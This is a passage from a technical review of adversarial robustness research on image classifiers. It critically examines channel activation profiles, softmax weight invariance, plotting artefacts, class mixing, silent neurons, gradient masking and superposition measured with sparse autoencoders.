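The two groups of channels are not the same, however. Yan and colleagues also plotted airplanes, for which the negatively relevant channels run from about rank 300 to 512. They report that these channels have average magnitudes above 0.1 on the normalised scale and fire on more than 40% of airplane images, which is not rare, though they do not specify whether the images are natural or attacked. The magnitudes are small, but about 210 channels at 0.1 have as much total activity as 21 channels at the maximum.

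Su and colleagues provide some context for the partial recovery. They continued adversarial training until their networks classified every attacked training image correctly, by which point the class averages of natural and attacked training images pointed in almost the same direction. On test images, however, the adversarially trained networks were even further from neural collapse than standard ones. A difference between the natural and attacked curves on test images is therefore not surprising, even if the same network responds almost identically to natural and attacked training images.

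They also found that TRADES, which likewise produces robust networks, does not lead to neural collapse. The spread of activations within each class was about ten times larger than with plain adversarial training. A network can therefore become robust without its weights closely matching its class averages, and the weight-sorted profile of a TRADES network may not look like the one Yan and colleagues plotted.

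As in the frequency plots, the adversarial curves mix successful and failed attacks. The automobile curve averages about 690 images that the network still classified correctly and 310 that it got wrong. If all the excess came from the 310 errors, the excess in those images would be about three times what the plot shows. If it was equally large in the other 690, it didn't prevent the network from classifying them correctly.

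### Automobiles and cats

The adversarially trained network is far less robust on some classes than on others. Under PGD-20, it classifies 69.0% of automobiles correctly but only 16.7% of cats. For automobiles, the most active channels tend to have the largest weights. For cats, the most active channels have positive weights but rank only about 26th to 125th by weight.

Yan and colleagues took this as a hint that a network would be more robust if its channels' activity followed their weights more closely, and built their CIFS module partly to test the idea. However, a comparison of two classes cannot establish a correlation. If alignment had nothing to do with robustness, the better-aligned class would still be the more robust one half the time.

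The paper's appendix plots other classes and gives a robust accuracy of 25.5% for deer, but it does not measure alignment. A better test would be to calculate the rank correlation between magnitude and weight for each of the ten classes, then correlate the results with the classes' robust accuracies. With only ten classes, the second correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would ideally include several networks.

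Later class-by-class studies have looked at accuracy or confidence and not at how activations line up with weights. They do confirm that the gap between the two classes is typical:

- Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, found gaps of up to 40 to 50 percentage points between the most and least robust classes in CIFAR-10 and three other datasets.
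- *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023), which gives difficult training images more weight, reports 74.5% for automobiles and 34.4% for cats.
- Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks by a guaranteed lower limit on the Euclidean size of a successful attack. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and dog in the other four. Automobile was the strongest in ten.

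These results also suggest that cats may simply be harder to recognise, an explanation that does not involve channels. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 91.4% for automobiles and 62.5% for cats with ordinary training and no attack. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) also reports uneven accuracy across classes in a network with standard training under attack, and attributes it to the dataset. Shah and colleagues point to the visual similarity between cats and dogs.

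That similarity could also produce the cat profile. Weights may reflect how much more a class activates a channel than the average class does. If so, a channel that responds to fur might fire strongly on cats but have only a moderate weight for them, because it also fires on dogs and deer. The most active cat channels would then rank somewhat below the top. Low robustness and poor alignment would have a common cause, so improving the alignment might do little for the robustness.

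There is also an arithmetical reason to expect some association. For $K$ channels, we can write the class score as

$$s_y = K\big(r\,\sigma_w\,\sigma_a + \bar{w}\,\bar{a}\big) + b_y$$

where $r$ is the correlation between weights and activations across channels, $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_a$ are their standard deviations, and $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{a}$ are their averages. If the averages and spreads stay the same, better alignment is just another name for a higher class score. Attacked images that the network still classifies correctly will tend to have a higher score for their true class, and the automobile curve contains about four times as many of them as the cat curve. So we cannot tell from the plots whether alignment makes a class robust or whether surviving the attack makes the average look aligned.

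### Does the sign of a weight mean anything?

There is a more basic difficulty with calling a channel positively or negatively relevant. The function that turns scores into probabilities, called *softmax*, depends only on the differences between scores. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, work out what this implies for a single channel. If we add a constant $\delta$ to the weight of channel $k$ for every class, each score rises by the same amount, $\delta a_k$, and the probabilities stay the same:

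$$\frac{e^{s_c+\delta a_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+\delta a_k}} = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A large enough $\delta$ turns a negative weight into a positive one. The network behaves exactly as before, but the channel now counts as positively relevant. We can do this for every channel at once by adding the same vector to every class's weights. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked this numerically with ten classes and 1,000 random activation vectors. Across 100 equivalent versions of the final layer, which also included a linear transformation of the activations, no probability changed by more than $3.43\times10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

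Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state the objection more generally. We can add any function of the image to all the class scores without changing the probabilities, so they call the gradient of a single score "meaningless" on its own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a network so that a heatmap based on the class scores no longer shows which part of the image supports the answer, while the probabilities stay the same.

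For a network trained in the usual way, the objection is weaker than it sounds. Training normally includes *weight decay*, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Of all the versions of a channel's weights that give the same predictions, the penalty favours the one that minimises

$$\sum_c (w_{c,k}+\delta)^2$$

The minimum is at $\delta = -\bar{w}_k$, where $\bar{w}_k$ is the average of the channel's weights over the classes, so weight decay favours weights that average zero. The University of Edinburgh course notes *w6c softmax regression* explain that such a penalty singles out one set of weights from all the equivalent ones.

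We can estimate how close the network of Yan and colleagues came to a zero average. For one image, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a final-layer weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{c,k}} = (p_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y])\,a_k$$

where the bracketed condition counts as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to one, so these gradients add up to zero over the classes. The cross-entropy therefore never moves a channel's average weight, and weight decay steadily shrinks it. Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 120 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0002, momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that started at 0.1. If they used batches of 128 images and applied the decay to the final layer, both common choices, the average would have shrunk to about 1/400 of its initial value.

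The signs in the plots have a relative meaning. A negative weight for automobile means that the channel contributes less to the automobile score than to the average score of the ten classes.

### Comparing the true class with its rival

An attack only has to raise the score of one rival class, not the average class, above that of the true class. The class-score formula implies that the relevant quantity is the difference between each channel's weights for the two classes, $w_{y,k}-w_{c,k}$. Adding the same constant to both weights leaves this difference unchanged, so the softmax objection does not apply.

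We can see what this adds by giving the earlier example two rival classes and keeping the attack and the automobile weights the same.

| Channel | Change in activation | Automobile weight | Truck weight | Ship weight | Change in lead over truck | Change in lead over ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
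| 4 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.00 | −0.90 |

Automobile's lead over truck falls from 0.29 to 0.14. Channel 4 does not contribute to this drop because it lowers both scores equally. Automobile's lead over ship falls from 0.99 to −0.08, so the network now predicts "ship", and channel 4 causes most of the change. The channel's automobile weight is −0.6 in both comparisons, so that weight alone does not show how much the channel changes the lead.

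Adding 0.7 to channel 4's weight for all three classes raises its automobile weight to 0.1, which makes the channel positively relevant. The automobile score now falls only from 0.94 to 0.87, and the extra activity in channel 4 seems to support the correct answer. But the differences between the automobile score and the truck and ship scores are unchanged, so the network still classifies the image as a ship. Weight decay would favour the original weights, because they averaged zero across the three classes.

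When the average is zero, the two measures have a simple relationship. For ten classes,

$$w_{y,k} = \frac{9}{10}\times\text{the average of } (w_{y,k}-w_{c,k}) \text{ over the nine rivals}$$

The relevance that Yan and colleagues plot thus summarises nine comparisons. If it is negative, the channel must favour at least one other class over the true class. The extra activity in the 150 over-active channels therefore helps some other class, but not necessarily the highest-scoring wrong class.

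PGD itself follows the differences. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a channel's activation is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k} = \sum_c p_c\,(w_{c,k}-w_{y,k})$$

Each rival class counts in proportion to its probability. If one rival has nearly all the probability outside the true class, the expression reduces to $(1-p_y)(w_{c,k}-w_{y,k})$. More activity in a channel then raises the loss exactly when the channel's weight is larger for the rival than for the true class, whatever the sign of either weight. PGD changes pixels and cannot set activations freely, but it can raise the loss by increasing activity in these channels. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) similarly relates a network's robustness to the gradient of the difference between two class scores.

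An error can often be described by comparing the true class with just one other class. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Yan and colleagues, the true class has the highest score for 46.6% of the images attacked with PGD-20 and is among the top two for 71.7%, so only one class outscores it in nearly half of the errors. Yan and colleagues also cite a finding by Tian and colleagues that attacked images usually end up in a class from the same broad group as the true class, such as another animal.

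For cats, it would therefore make sense to sort the channels by cat weight minus dog weight, using the attacked images that the network classifies as dogs. The active channels at ranks 26 to 125 all count in favour of "cat" in the original plot. If their dog weights are equally high, they don't help the network distinguish the two animals, and making their activations follow the cat weights more closely would not prevent these errors.

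## What sorting, normalising and averaging do to the curves

The shape of a channel profile depends partly on how researchers order the channels, scale the values and group the images. Some features of the published curves could appear even if the attack did not tend to affect particular channels more than others.

### Sort order

Bai and colleagues sort the natural and adversarial magnitudes separately, which can hide changes in individual channels. Suppose four channels have natural magnitudes of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an attack changes them to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two sorted curves are identical, although every channel has changed. In general, sorting both sets of values makes the total difference between them as small as any pairing can:

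$$\sum_k \big|m^{\text{adv}}_{(k)}-m^{\text{nat}}_{(k)}\big| \;\le\; \sum_k \big|m^{\text{adv}}_{k}-m^{\text{nat}}_{k}\big|$$

Here $(k)$ stands for the $k$-th largest value. The gap between the sorted curves is a lower limit on how much the individual channels changed, so channels may still respond differently to natural and attacked images even though the curves nearly match after adversarial training. Sorting preserves the sum of the values, so the plots can support a claim about total activity if both curves use the same scale.

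The frequency plots sort channels by how often they fire on natural images and use that order for both curves, which allows a comparison channel by channel. The natural curve therefore always falls from left to right, while the adversarial curve can rise and fall. Suppose four channels fire on 90, 70, 30 and 10% of natural images and on 30, 90, 10 and 70% of attacked ones. Activity seems more evenly spread on the attacked images, because the left half of the plot averages 60% and the right half 40%, compared with 80% and 20% on natural images. But both sets contain the same four frequencies. Sorting the adversarial frequencies separately would show whether firing has become more even or has only moved between channels.

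Limits at both ends of the plot also matter. A channel that never fires on natural images can only gain firings, and one that always fires can only lose them. Suppose an attack flipped each channel between firing and not firing on a random 10% of 1,000 images. A natural count of $n$ would become, on average,

$$0.9n + 0.1(1000-n) = 100 + 0.8n$$

Counts of 950, 500 and 20 would change to 860, 500 and 116. The counts would rise for rarely used channels and fall for frequently used ones, even though the attack affected every channel in the same way.

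Yan and colleagues avoid the first problem by sorting channels by final-layer weight, so neither curve determines the order. The activations still have a lower limit of zero.

### Dividing by the maximum

Yan and colleagues do not say whether they divide the natural and attacked magnitudes by the same maximum. If they divide each set by its own maximum, magnitudes of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25, and so do magnitudes of 4.0, 2.0 and 1.0. The natural and attacked curves would then be identical even if the attack doubled every activation.

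Dividing each curve by its own maximum could also create differences that do not exist. Suppose an attack lowers the strongest channel from 10 to 5 and leaves two others at 1. After division, those two seem to rise from 0.1 to 0.2. In the standard network, attacked images activate the positively weighted channels less, so separate divisors would exaggerate the activity in the negatively weighted ones. Readers can check the plots for this, because curves scaled separately would both peak at exactly 1.

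The magnitude plots of Bai and colleagues may have the same problem. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 1 for all four networks, although they differ in architecture and training, which suggests some rescaling. If each curve was scaled separately, a higher adversarial curve would mean that activity was spread more evenly relative to the strongest channel, not necessarily that the attack had boosted the signal. Reporting the total activation before rescaling would show whether it had.

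### What counts as firing

A threshold of 1% of the largest activation is low. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, each final feature map has 4 by 4 positions. A channel that responds at only one of these 16 positions still fires if that response exceeds 16% of the largest channel activation. The frequency plots count it the same as a channel that responds strongly at every position.

Bai and colleagues rightly warn against comparing activation frequencies between networks, because the threshold for counting a channel as active depends on the network's largest activation. A channel with an activation of 0.5 counts as active if the largest activation is 10, but not if it is 100. The same problem would arise within one network if natural and attacked images had separate thresholds.

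The CAS paper reports a stable pattern at thresholds of 0.5%, 1% and 5% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and a version with the CAS module. It does not repeat the test on the standard network, where the flattening is most pronounced.

It is also unclear whether they varied a threshold on activation value or on activation count. Researchers must decide whether a channel fires on each image before they can count its firings, so a count threshold could only remove channels that seldom fire. If the busiest channel fired on 1,000 images, the three thresholds would remove channels with at most 5, 10 or 50 firings and leave the rest of the curve unchanged, so the pattern would almost certainly be stable. If they varied the activation value, the check is a more serious test over a tenfold range.

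The later paper *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) defines a channel's magnitude using the largest value in its feature map for each image, rather than the average, and then averages these maxima over the class. If an attack changes a map's values from 5, 0, 1 and 2 to 5, 3, 3 and 3, the average rises from 2 to 3.5 but the maximum stays at 5. Weak extra responses in the background could therefore raise the magnitude under the average-based definition but not under this one.

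| Profile | Value for one image | Order of channels |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, magnitude | Average over the map | Each curve by its own size |
| Bai and colleagues, frequency | Average over the map | Natural frequency |
| Yan and colleagues, both | Average over the map | Final-layer weight |
| *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling*, magnitude | Maximum of the map | Natural magnitude |

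### Averages can mix several classes

Misclassification alone could flatten a frequency curve if the network assigns the attacked images of one class to several other classes. The following invented numbers illustrate how large this effect could be.

A network has six channels and three classes, A, B and C. Each class has two channels of its own, which each activate on 90% of its images, while the other four each activate on 10%. An attack then gives half of the A images the activations of ordinary B images and the other half those of ordinary C images.

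| Images | Ch. 1 | Ch. 2 | Ch. 3 | Ch. 4 | Ch. 5 | Ch. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Natural B | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Natural C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Attacked A, every attack succeeds | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Attacked A, half the attacks succeed | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Channels 3 to 6 seldom fire on natural A images but often fire on attacked ones. Each is among the most useful channels for another class, although in a plot for class A they would look like redundant channels that the attack had switched on. The attack has not increased total activity, as an average of 2.2 channels fire per image in every row. The flat curve is an average over the group, and activity within individual images is no more even than before.

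In the last row, the rarely used channels fire more often on attacked images, as they still do after adversarial training. But the usual channels also fall from 90% to 50%, whereas Bai and colleagues found similar natural and adversarial frequencies for most channels. The fall would be smaller if the classes shared their most common channels, as airplanes and ships might when both appear against a blue background. Class mixing also does not by itself explain why magnitudes rise in standard networks, so it may account for only part of the pattern.

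Researchers could estimate that part for a real network. Let $r_{c,k}$ be the share of natural images of class $c$ that fire channel $k$, let $q$ be the share of attacks that succeed, and let $\pi_c$ be the share of those successes that end in class $c$. If mixing is the only effect, the frequency for attacked images of class $y$ should be

$$\hat r_k = (1-q)\,r_{y,k} + q\sum_{c\ne y}\pi_c\,r_{c,k}$$

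Any difference between this prediction and the measured curve would need another explanation, such as channels that respond to the attack itself.

### Splitting images by attack success

The formula assumes that failed attacks leave the activations unchanged. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) measured successful and failed attacks separately in four ResNet-18s and one WideResNet-34-10, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10.

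They first identified the channels most important to each class. One of their two ranking methods removes a channel and measures how far the class score falls. At the penultimate layer of ResNet-18, the average fall is $w_{c,k}\,m_k$, the channel's weight times its magnitude on natural images of that class. This ranking therefore combines the weights that Yan and colleagues sorted by with the activity that Bai and colleagues measured. Kulkarni and Weng then attacked the networks with PGD-50 and calculated the percentage changes in activation, averaged here over the five networks:

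| Channels important to | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| The true class | −33% | −48% |
| The wrongly predicted class | +33% | Not applicable |
| Other classes | About 0% | −4% |
| No class | About 0% | −12% |

The successful attacks fit the class-mixing explanation well. Activity moves from the true class's channels to the predicted class's channels, while channels that aren't important for any class change by at most about 2% in each of the five networks. This is evidence against the idea that successful attacks work mainly by activating redundant channels.

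Failed attacks do not fit the simple formula, because they also change the activations. They reduce activations only on average, although Kulkarni and Weng write that they reduce the activations of all neurons. In the WideResNet trained with TRADES and an added weight perturbation, failed attacks raised the activations of other classes' channels by 13% and those of the unimportant channels by 4%. Activations can therefore rise without a misclassification.

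In this study, "unimportant" does not mean "rarely used". Kulkarni and Weng's defence keeps 50 important channels per class on CIFAR-10. If this analysis used the same number, the ten classes could cover 500 of a ResNet-18's 512 channels, leaving only 12 as unimportant. A channel that seldom fires on airplanes would then usually be important to some other class.

### Comparing attacked images with the predicted class

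If class mixing is the whole explanation, an attacked airplane that the network calls a ship should have the activations of an ordinary ship. The "cluster leaping" that Su and colleagues found in standard networks supports this for the average direction of the activations. Other studies of networks without adversarial training found differences from both classes:

- Das, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Bluff*, compared successful attacks on InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, with natural images of both the original and the target class. When attacks turned diamondback snakes into vine snakes, they strongly activated some channels that were not among the ten most active in their layer for either class. Several responded to blue, although vine snakes are green.
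- Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, traced how pixels contribute to the feature maps of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. By their measure, images attacked with FGSM were further from natural images of the target class than the originals had been. The measure covers 5,696 feature maps in 18 layers, of which the last layer contributes only 512.
- *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) examined one attacked example involving the classes "0" and "9". Four units changed in line with the difference between the classes, while others changed strongly with no apparent effect on the prediction.
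- Park, Hohman and Chau (2019), in *NeuralDivergence*, show a cat image that a network classified as a dog after an attack changed one pixel. Its activations were quite different from those of most dog images.

The last two are single examples, and none of the four reproduces the sorted profiles from the penultimate layer of ResNet-18.

The ResNet-50 comparison in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* includes many more images. In the standard network, the features of attacked and natural images hardly overlapped after the last block, even where they might correspond to background. This may still be compatible with cluster leaping, because Su and colleagues compared the directions of class averages, while the ResNet-50 study compressed feature vectors from individual positions into a two-dimensional plot. An attacked image could move toward the average of another class and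 still have a longer feature vector or some unusual features.

The two distributions match closely in adversarially trained networks. Class mixing is a more plausible explanation for the excess that remains there than for the whole pattern in standard networks.

### Changing the attack's target and strength

Targeted attacks would be a sharper test of whether the flattening comes from mixing or from a fixed set of redundant channels. In the six-channel example, an attack that always aims for class B would produce 10, 10, 90, 90, 10 and 10%, which is as uneven as the natural profile. An attack that aims for C would raise channels 5 and 6 instead. If mixing causes the flattening, the flattening should largely disappear when all attacks aim for the same class, and the channels that become more active should change with the target. If redundant channels cause it, the same channels should become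 more active whatever the target.

The attack's objective can also affect the curves. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) distinguishes attacks that mainly lower the true class's score, attacks that mainly raise the target's score, and attacks that do both. An attack of the first kind might lower the left side of a frequency plot without raising the right side much, so a profile from one version of PGD may not represent attacks in general.

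Varying the attack strength would test the formula more directly. In the example, the frequency of channels 3 to 6 is $10+40q$ per cent, so their excess grows in proportion to $q$, the share of successful attacks. If the excess kept growing after every attack had succeeded, mixing with a constant set of predicted classes could not explain the further increase. Bai and colleagues ran PGD-20 at five strengths from 2/255 to 32/255, but reported only accuracy, and only for networks with their CAS module.

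Das and colleagues compared channel activity across ten attack strengths, using attacks with a limited Euclidean length. In the snake example, an attack of strength 0.1 relied on more channels outside both classes' usual sets than an attack of strength 0.5 did. If this holds for other classes and networks, weak attacks may depend more on unusual channels, while strong ones make an image's activations more like those of the target class.

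## How many channels an adversarially trained network keeps in use

Some researchers have counted active features over a whole dataset, because a profile for one class does not show how many channels a network uses overall. They found that adversarial training seems to make many features inactive in a small digit classifier, but makes the feature maps of larger networks denser.

### About 400 silent neurons

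In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) summed the absolute activation of each penultimate neuron over the MNIST test images. A neuron with a sum of zero is silent, meaning that no test image activates it. Every neuron was active for at least some images after standard training, but about 400 of the 1,024 were effectively silent after adversarial training.

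The network has the architecture that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST: two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, then a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons. Each fully connected neuron takes in the previous layer's whole output and produces one number per image, so it has no feature map to average. It is silent over 10,000 test images if all 10,000 numbers are zero. A channel in the last block of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 is harder to silence because it produces 16 numbers per image, and all 160,000 must be zero. We would therefore expect fewer silent channels than silent neurons even if adversarial training had the same tendency to silence units in both networks.

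Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to ignore features that an attack can exploit. They do not report whether the neurons also stay inactive on attacked images, which we would need to know to test this. In the frequency plots of Bai and colleagues, the channels that natural airplane images rarely activate still activate more often on attacked images.

The original aim of the study was to find a cheaper substitute for adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues estimated how far an attack must change each pixel for a wrong class $c$ to overtake the true class $y$, assuming that the scores change linearly:

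$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{s_y - s_c}{\|\nabla_x s_y - \nabla_x s_c\|_1}$$

The numerator is the true class's lead. The denominator adds up the absolute effect of every pixel on that lead. Adversarial training reduced both, but it reduced the denominator much more. The researchers therefore tried two ways of keeping the scores or the gaps between them small, in the hope that the gradients would shrink as well:

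- *Label smoothing* trains the network toward less certain answers. With a smoothing parameter of 0.2 and ten classes, the target probability is 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0.
- *Logit squeezing* adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the size of the class scores.

Label smoothing and logit squeezing also silenced roughly 400 neurons when combined with random noise on the training images. Under PGD-40 at a bound of 0.3 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), label smoothing with noise reached 76.8% accuracy and logit squeezing with noise reached 72.4%, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training and about 11% for noise alone. Without noise, both methods had 0% accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues also plotted the neurons of a network trained with noise alone but do not give a count for it, so the noise may account for some of the silenced neurons.

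### Stronger attacks on the silent networks

If silencing exploitable features makes a network robust, all three kinds of network should withstand stronger attacks. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested logit squeezing on MNIST with nominally the same penalty and noise. Their network had an accuracy of 70.6% under PGD-40, close to the figure that Shafahi and colleagues report. When they used larger steps, 200 steps per attempt and 10,000 random starting points for each image, accuracy fell to 5.0%. The same attack reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 95.2% to 88.0%.

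They found that logit squeezing leaves many local peaks in the loss around an image, where PGD can get stuck before it reaches a misclassification. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 16/255, the stronger attack reversed the ranking of logit squeezing and adversarial training. Under PGD-10, logit squeezing had 27.0% accuracy and adversarial training had 16.0%, but under the stronger attack they had 1.7% and 6.7%.

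Shafahi and colleagues tried stronger attacks on CIFAR networks, but not on the MNIST networks with the silent neurons. For one logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 network, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 40.9%. Using nine random starts made little difference.

Label smoothing has a similar record. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing parameter of 0.9 and no added noise. Its accuracy was 74.8% under PGD-20, but only 6.9% under AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size, and 0.15% under an attack that used 20 starting points chosen to be more varied. An adversarially trained network had 49% to 52% accuracy under all three attacks.

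*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also reports that methods that restrain the class scores have zero robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong targeted attack, unless they are combined with adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows that even with adversarial training, label smoothing can hide useful gradients from an attack and inflate the network's measured robustness.

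The evidence is strongest against logit squeezing, because Mosbach and colleagues nearly repeated the original MNIST set-up. But they did not count silent neurons, and Fu and colleagues used a different dataset and no noise. If networks trained in these ways do silence 400 neurons, a network can have many silent neurons and almost no robustness. The silence might come from keeping the scores small, which all three training methods do.

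### Three filters out of 32

Mądry and colleagues had already found a more extreme reduction in the first layer of the same MNIST architecture. They inspected two adversarially trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both used only three of the 32 first-layer filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter does not detect an edge or any other pattern. It only multiplies each pixel by a constant and subtracts a threshold before the ReLU:

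$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

This helps against an attack that can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 0.3$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, any pixel with a value below 0.2 gives zero both before and after the attack. A white pixel gives 0.5, and the attack can lower this only to 0.2. MNIST digits consist mostly of nearly black and nearly white pixels, so a threshold removes much of the attack and little of the digit. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, so we should not expect the same filters to work for CIFAR-10.

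Having a single weight also limits how much an attack can change a filter's output where that output is not zero. Before the ReLU, the change is at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the filter's absolute weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, an attack can change the output by up to 1.35 if the filter has nine weights of 0.5, but only by up to 0.15 if it has one.

Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Using few filters may help adversarially trained networks resist attacks, but it did not make a network robust by itself.

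### Denser and more similar feature maps

In larger convolutional networks, Carletti and colleagues found more activity after adversarial training. They studied ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and several ResNets and VGG16 on ImageNet. Most of their adversarially trained networks were trained on perturbations with a bounded Euclidean norm.

They call a feature map *active* if at least one position exceeds a threshold, and *densely active* if at least 95% of positions do. To measure similarity, they write each active map as a list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair:

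$$S(i,j) = \frac{f_i\cdot f_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|f_j\|}$$

Maps with a similarity above 0.95 go into the same cluster. The number of clusters is the *effective number of active channels*, and a map is redundant if it shares its cluster with another. The following invented maps have four positions each and an activity threshold of zero:

| Map | Values | Active | Densely active | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
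| 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | Yes | No | I |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0, 0 | Yes | No | I |
| 3 | 0, 0, 3, 1 | Yes | No | II |
| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | Yes | Yes | III |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No | No | None |

Four maps are active, but the effective number is three because map 2 is just map 1 multiplied by two.

Carletti and colleagues counted the maps at each block's output that were densely active on every image. Adversarially trained networks had more of them in every architecture and dataset, and the number usually rose with the training bound. Redundant maps also became more common as robustness increased, especially in networks with more capacity. They plot the counts for each block but don't give exact numbers.

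They argue that both changes reduce what the network can compute. A ReLU doesn't change positive values, so it has almost no effect on a map that is dense on every image. They also suggest that the always-active maps might act as gates that control the information from the others, but leave this idea to future work.

The two findings may not be fully independent. Cosine similarity does not subtract a map's average, so two dense maps with fairly even values score close to 1 whatever they respond to. For example, the maps (5, 5, 4, 4) and (3, 3, 3, 3) have a similarity of 0.994, although the first varies between the top and bottom of the image and the second is constant. If adversarial training makes maps denser, it will tend to raise this measure of redundancy as well. Subtracting each map's average first would separate the two effects.

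An active channel can also have little influence on the network's prediction. In another experiment, Carletti and colleagues retrained only the final linear layer of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on natural images. For a network trained with a Euclidean bound of 3, accuracy on natural images rose from 59.3% to 67.7%, while robust accuracy fell from 22.9% to 8.7%. With a bound of 0.5, both accuracies changed by about one point or less.

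The penultimate layer of the more strongly trained network evidently still contained predictive features that an attack could exploit, but the original final layer made little use of them. This is evidence that, at least in ResNet-18, adversarial training does not work mainly by suppressing such features.

### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

So far, each feature has been a neuron or a channel. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many channels. The layer's activation vector $h$ is then a sum of directions $f_i$, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature, plus a constant:

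$$h = \sum_i a_i f_i + b$$

If there are more features than channels, their directions cannot all be at right angles. A feature with strength $a_i$ and direction $f_i$ then produces a false signal of $a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j)$ in feature $j$, whose direction is $f_j$. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the false signals stay small. But an attack can raise many features together so that their false signals add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.005 per feature to the target, or 0.5 in total.

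Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this interference is a major cause of adversarial examples. They first tested the idea in small artificial networks that compress 100 known features into 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

In a real network nobody knows the true features, so Gorton and Lewis used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. It turns an activation vector $h$ into feature strengths $z$ and then back into an approximation $h'$:

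$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}z$$

One version minimises $\|h-h'\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the second term penalises the total feature strength. Another keeps only the $k$ strongest features.

They counted the active autoencoder features in ResNet-18 on ImageNet, using 100,000 images for each condition:

| Layer | Natural | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to natural |
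|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 times |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 times |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 times |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 times |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 times |

Stage 4 is the penultimate layer, and the large increase there under PGD fits the stronger and more widespread channel activity that Bai and colleagues found in standard networks. But the increase could have causes other than interference. If an attack makes all the activations larger, more features will rise above zero. If the autoencoder was trained only on natural images, it may need many features to approximate activations unlike those in its training data. FGSM hardly changes the count in stage 4, so if it also made the network misclassify most images, misclassification doesn't require the extra features.

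The counts are reported without a training bound, so they do not show whether adversarial training reduces the number of active features. Gorton and Lewis varied the bound only in a separate test of reconstruction error. They compared networks trained with Euclidean bounds of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and allowed the autoencoder 8, 16 or 32 features per image. For a given number of features, the error was lower for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

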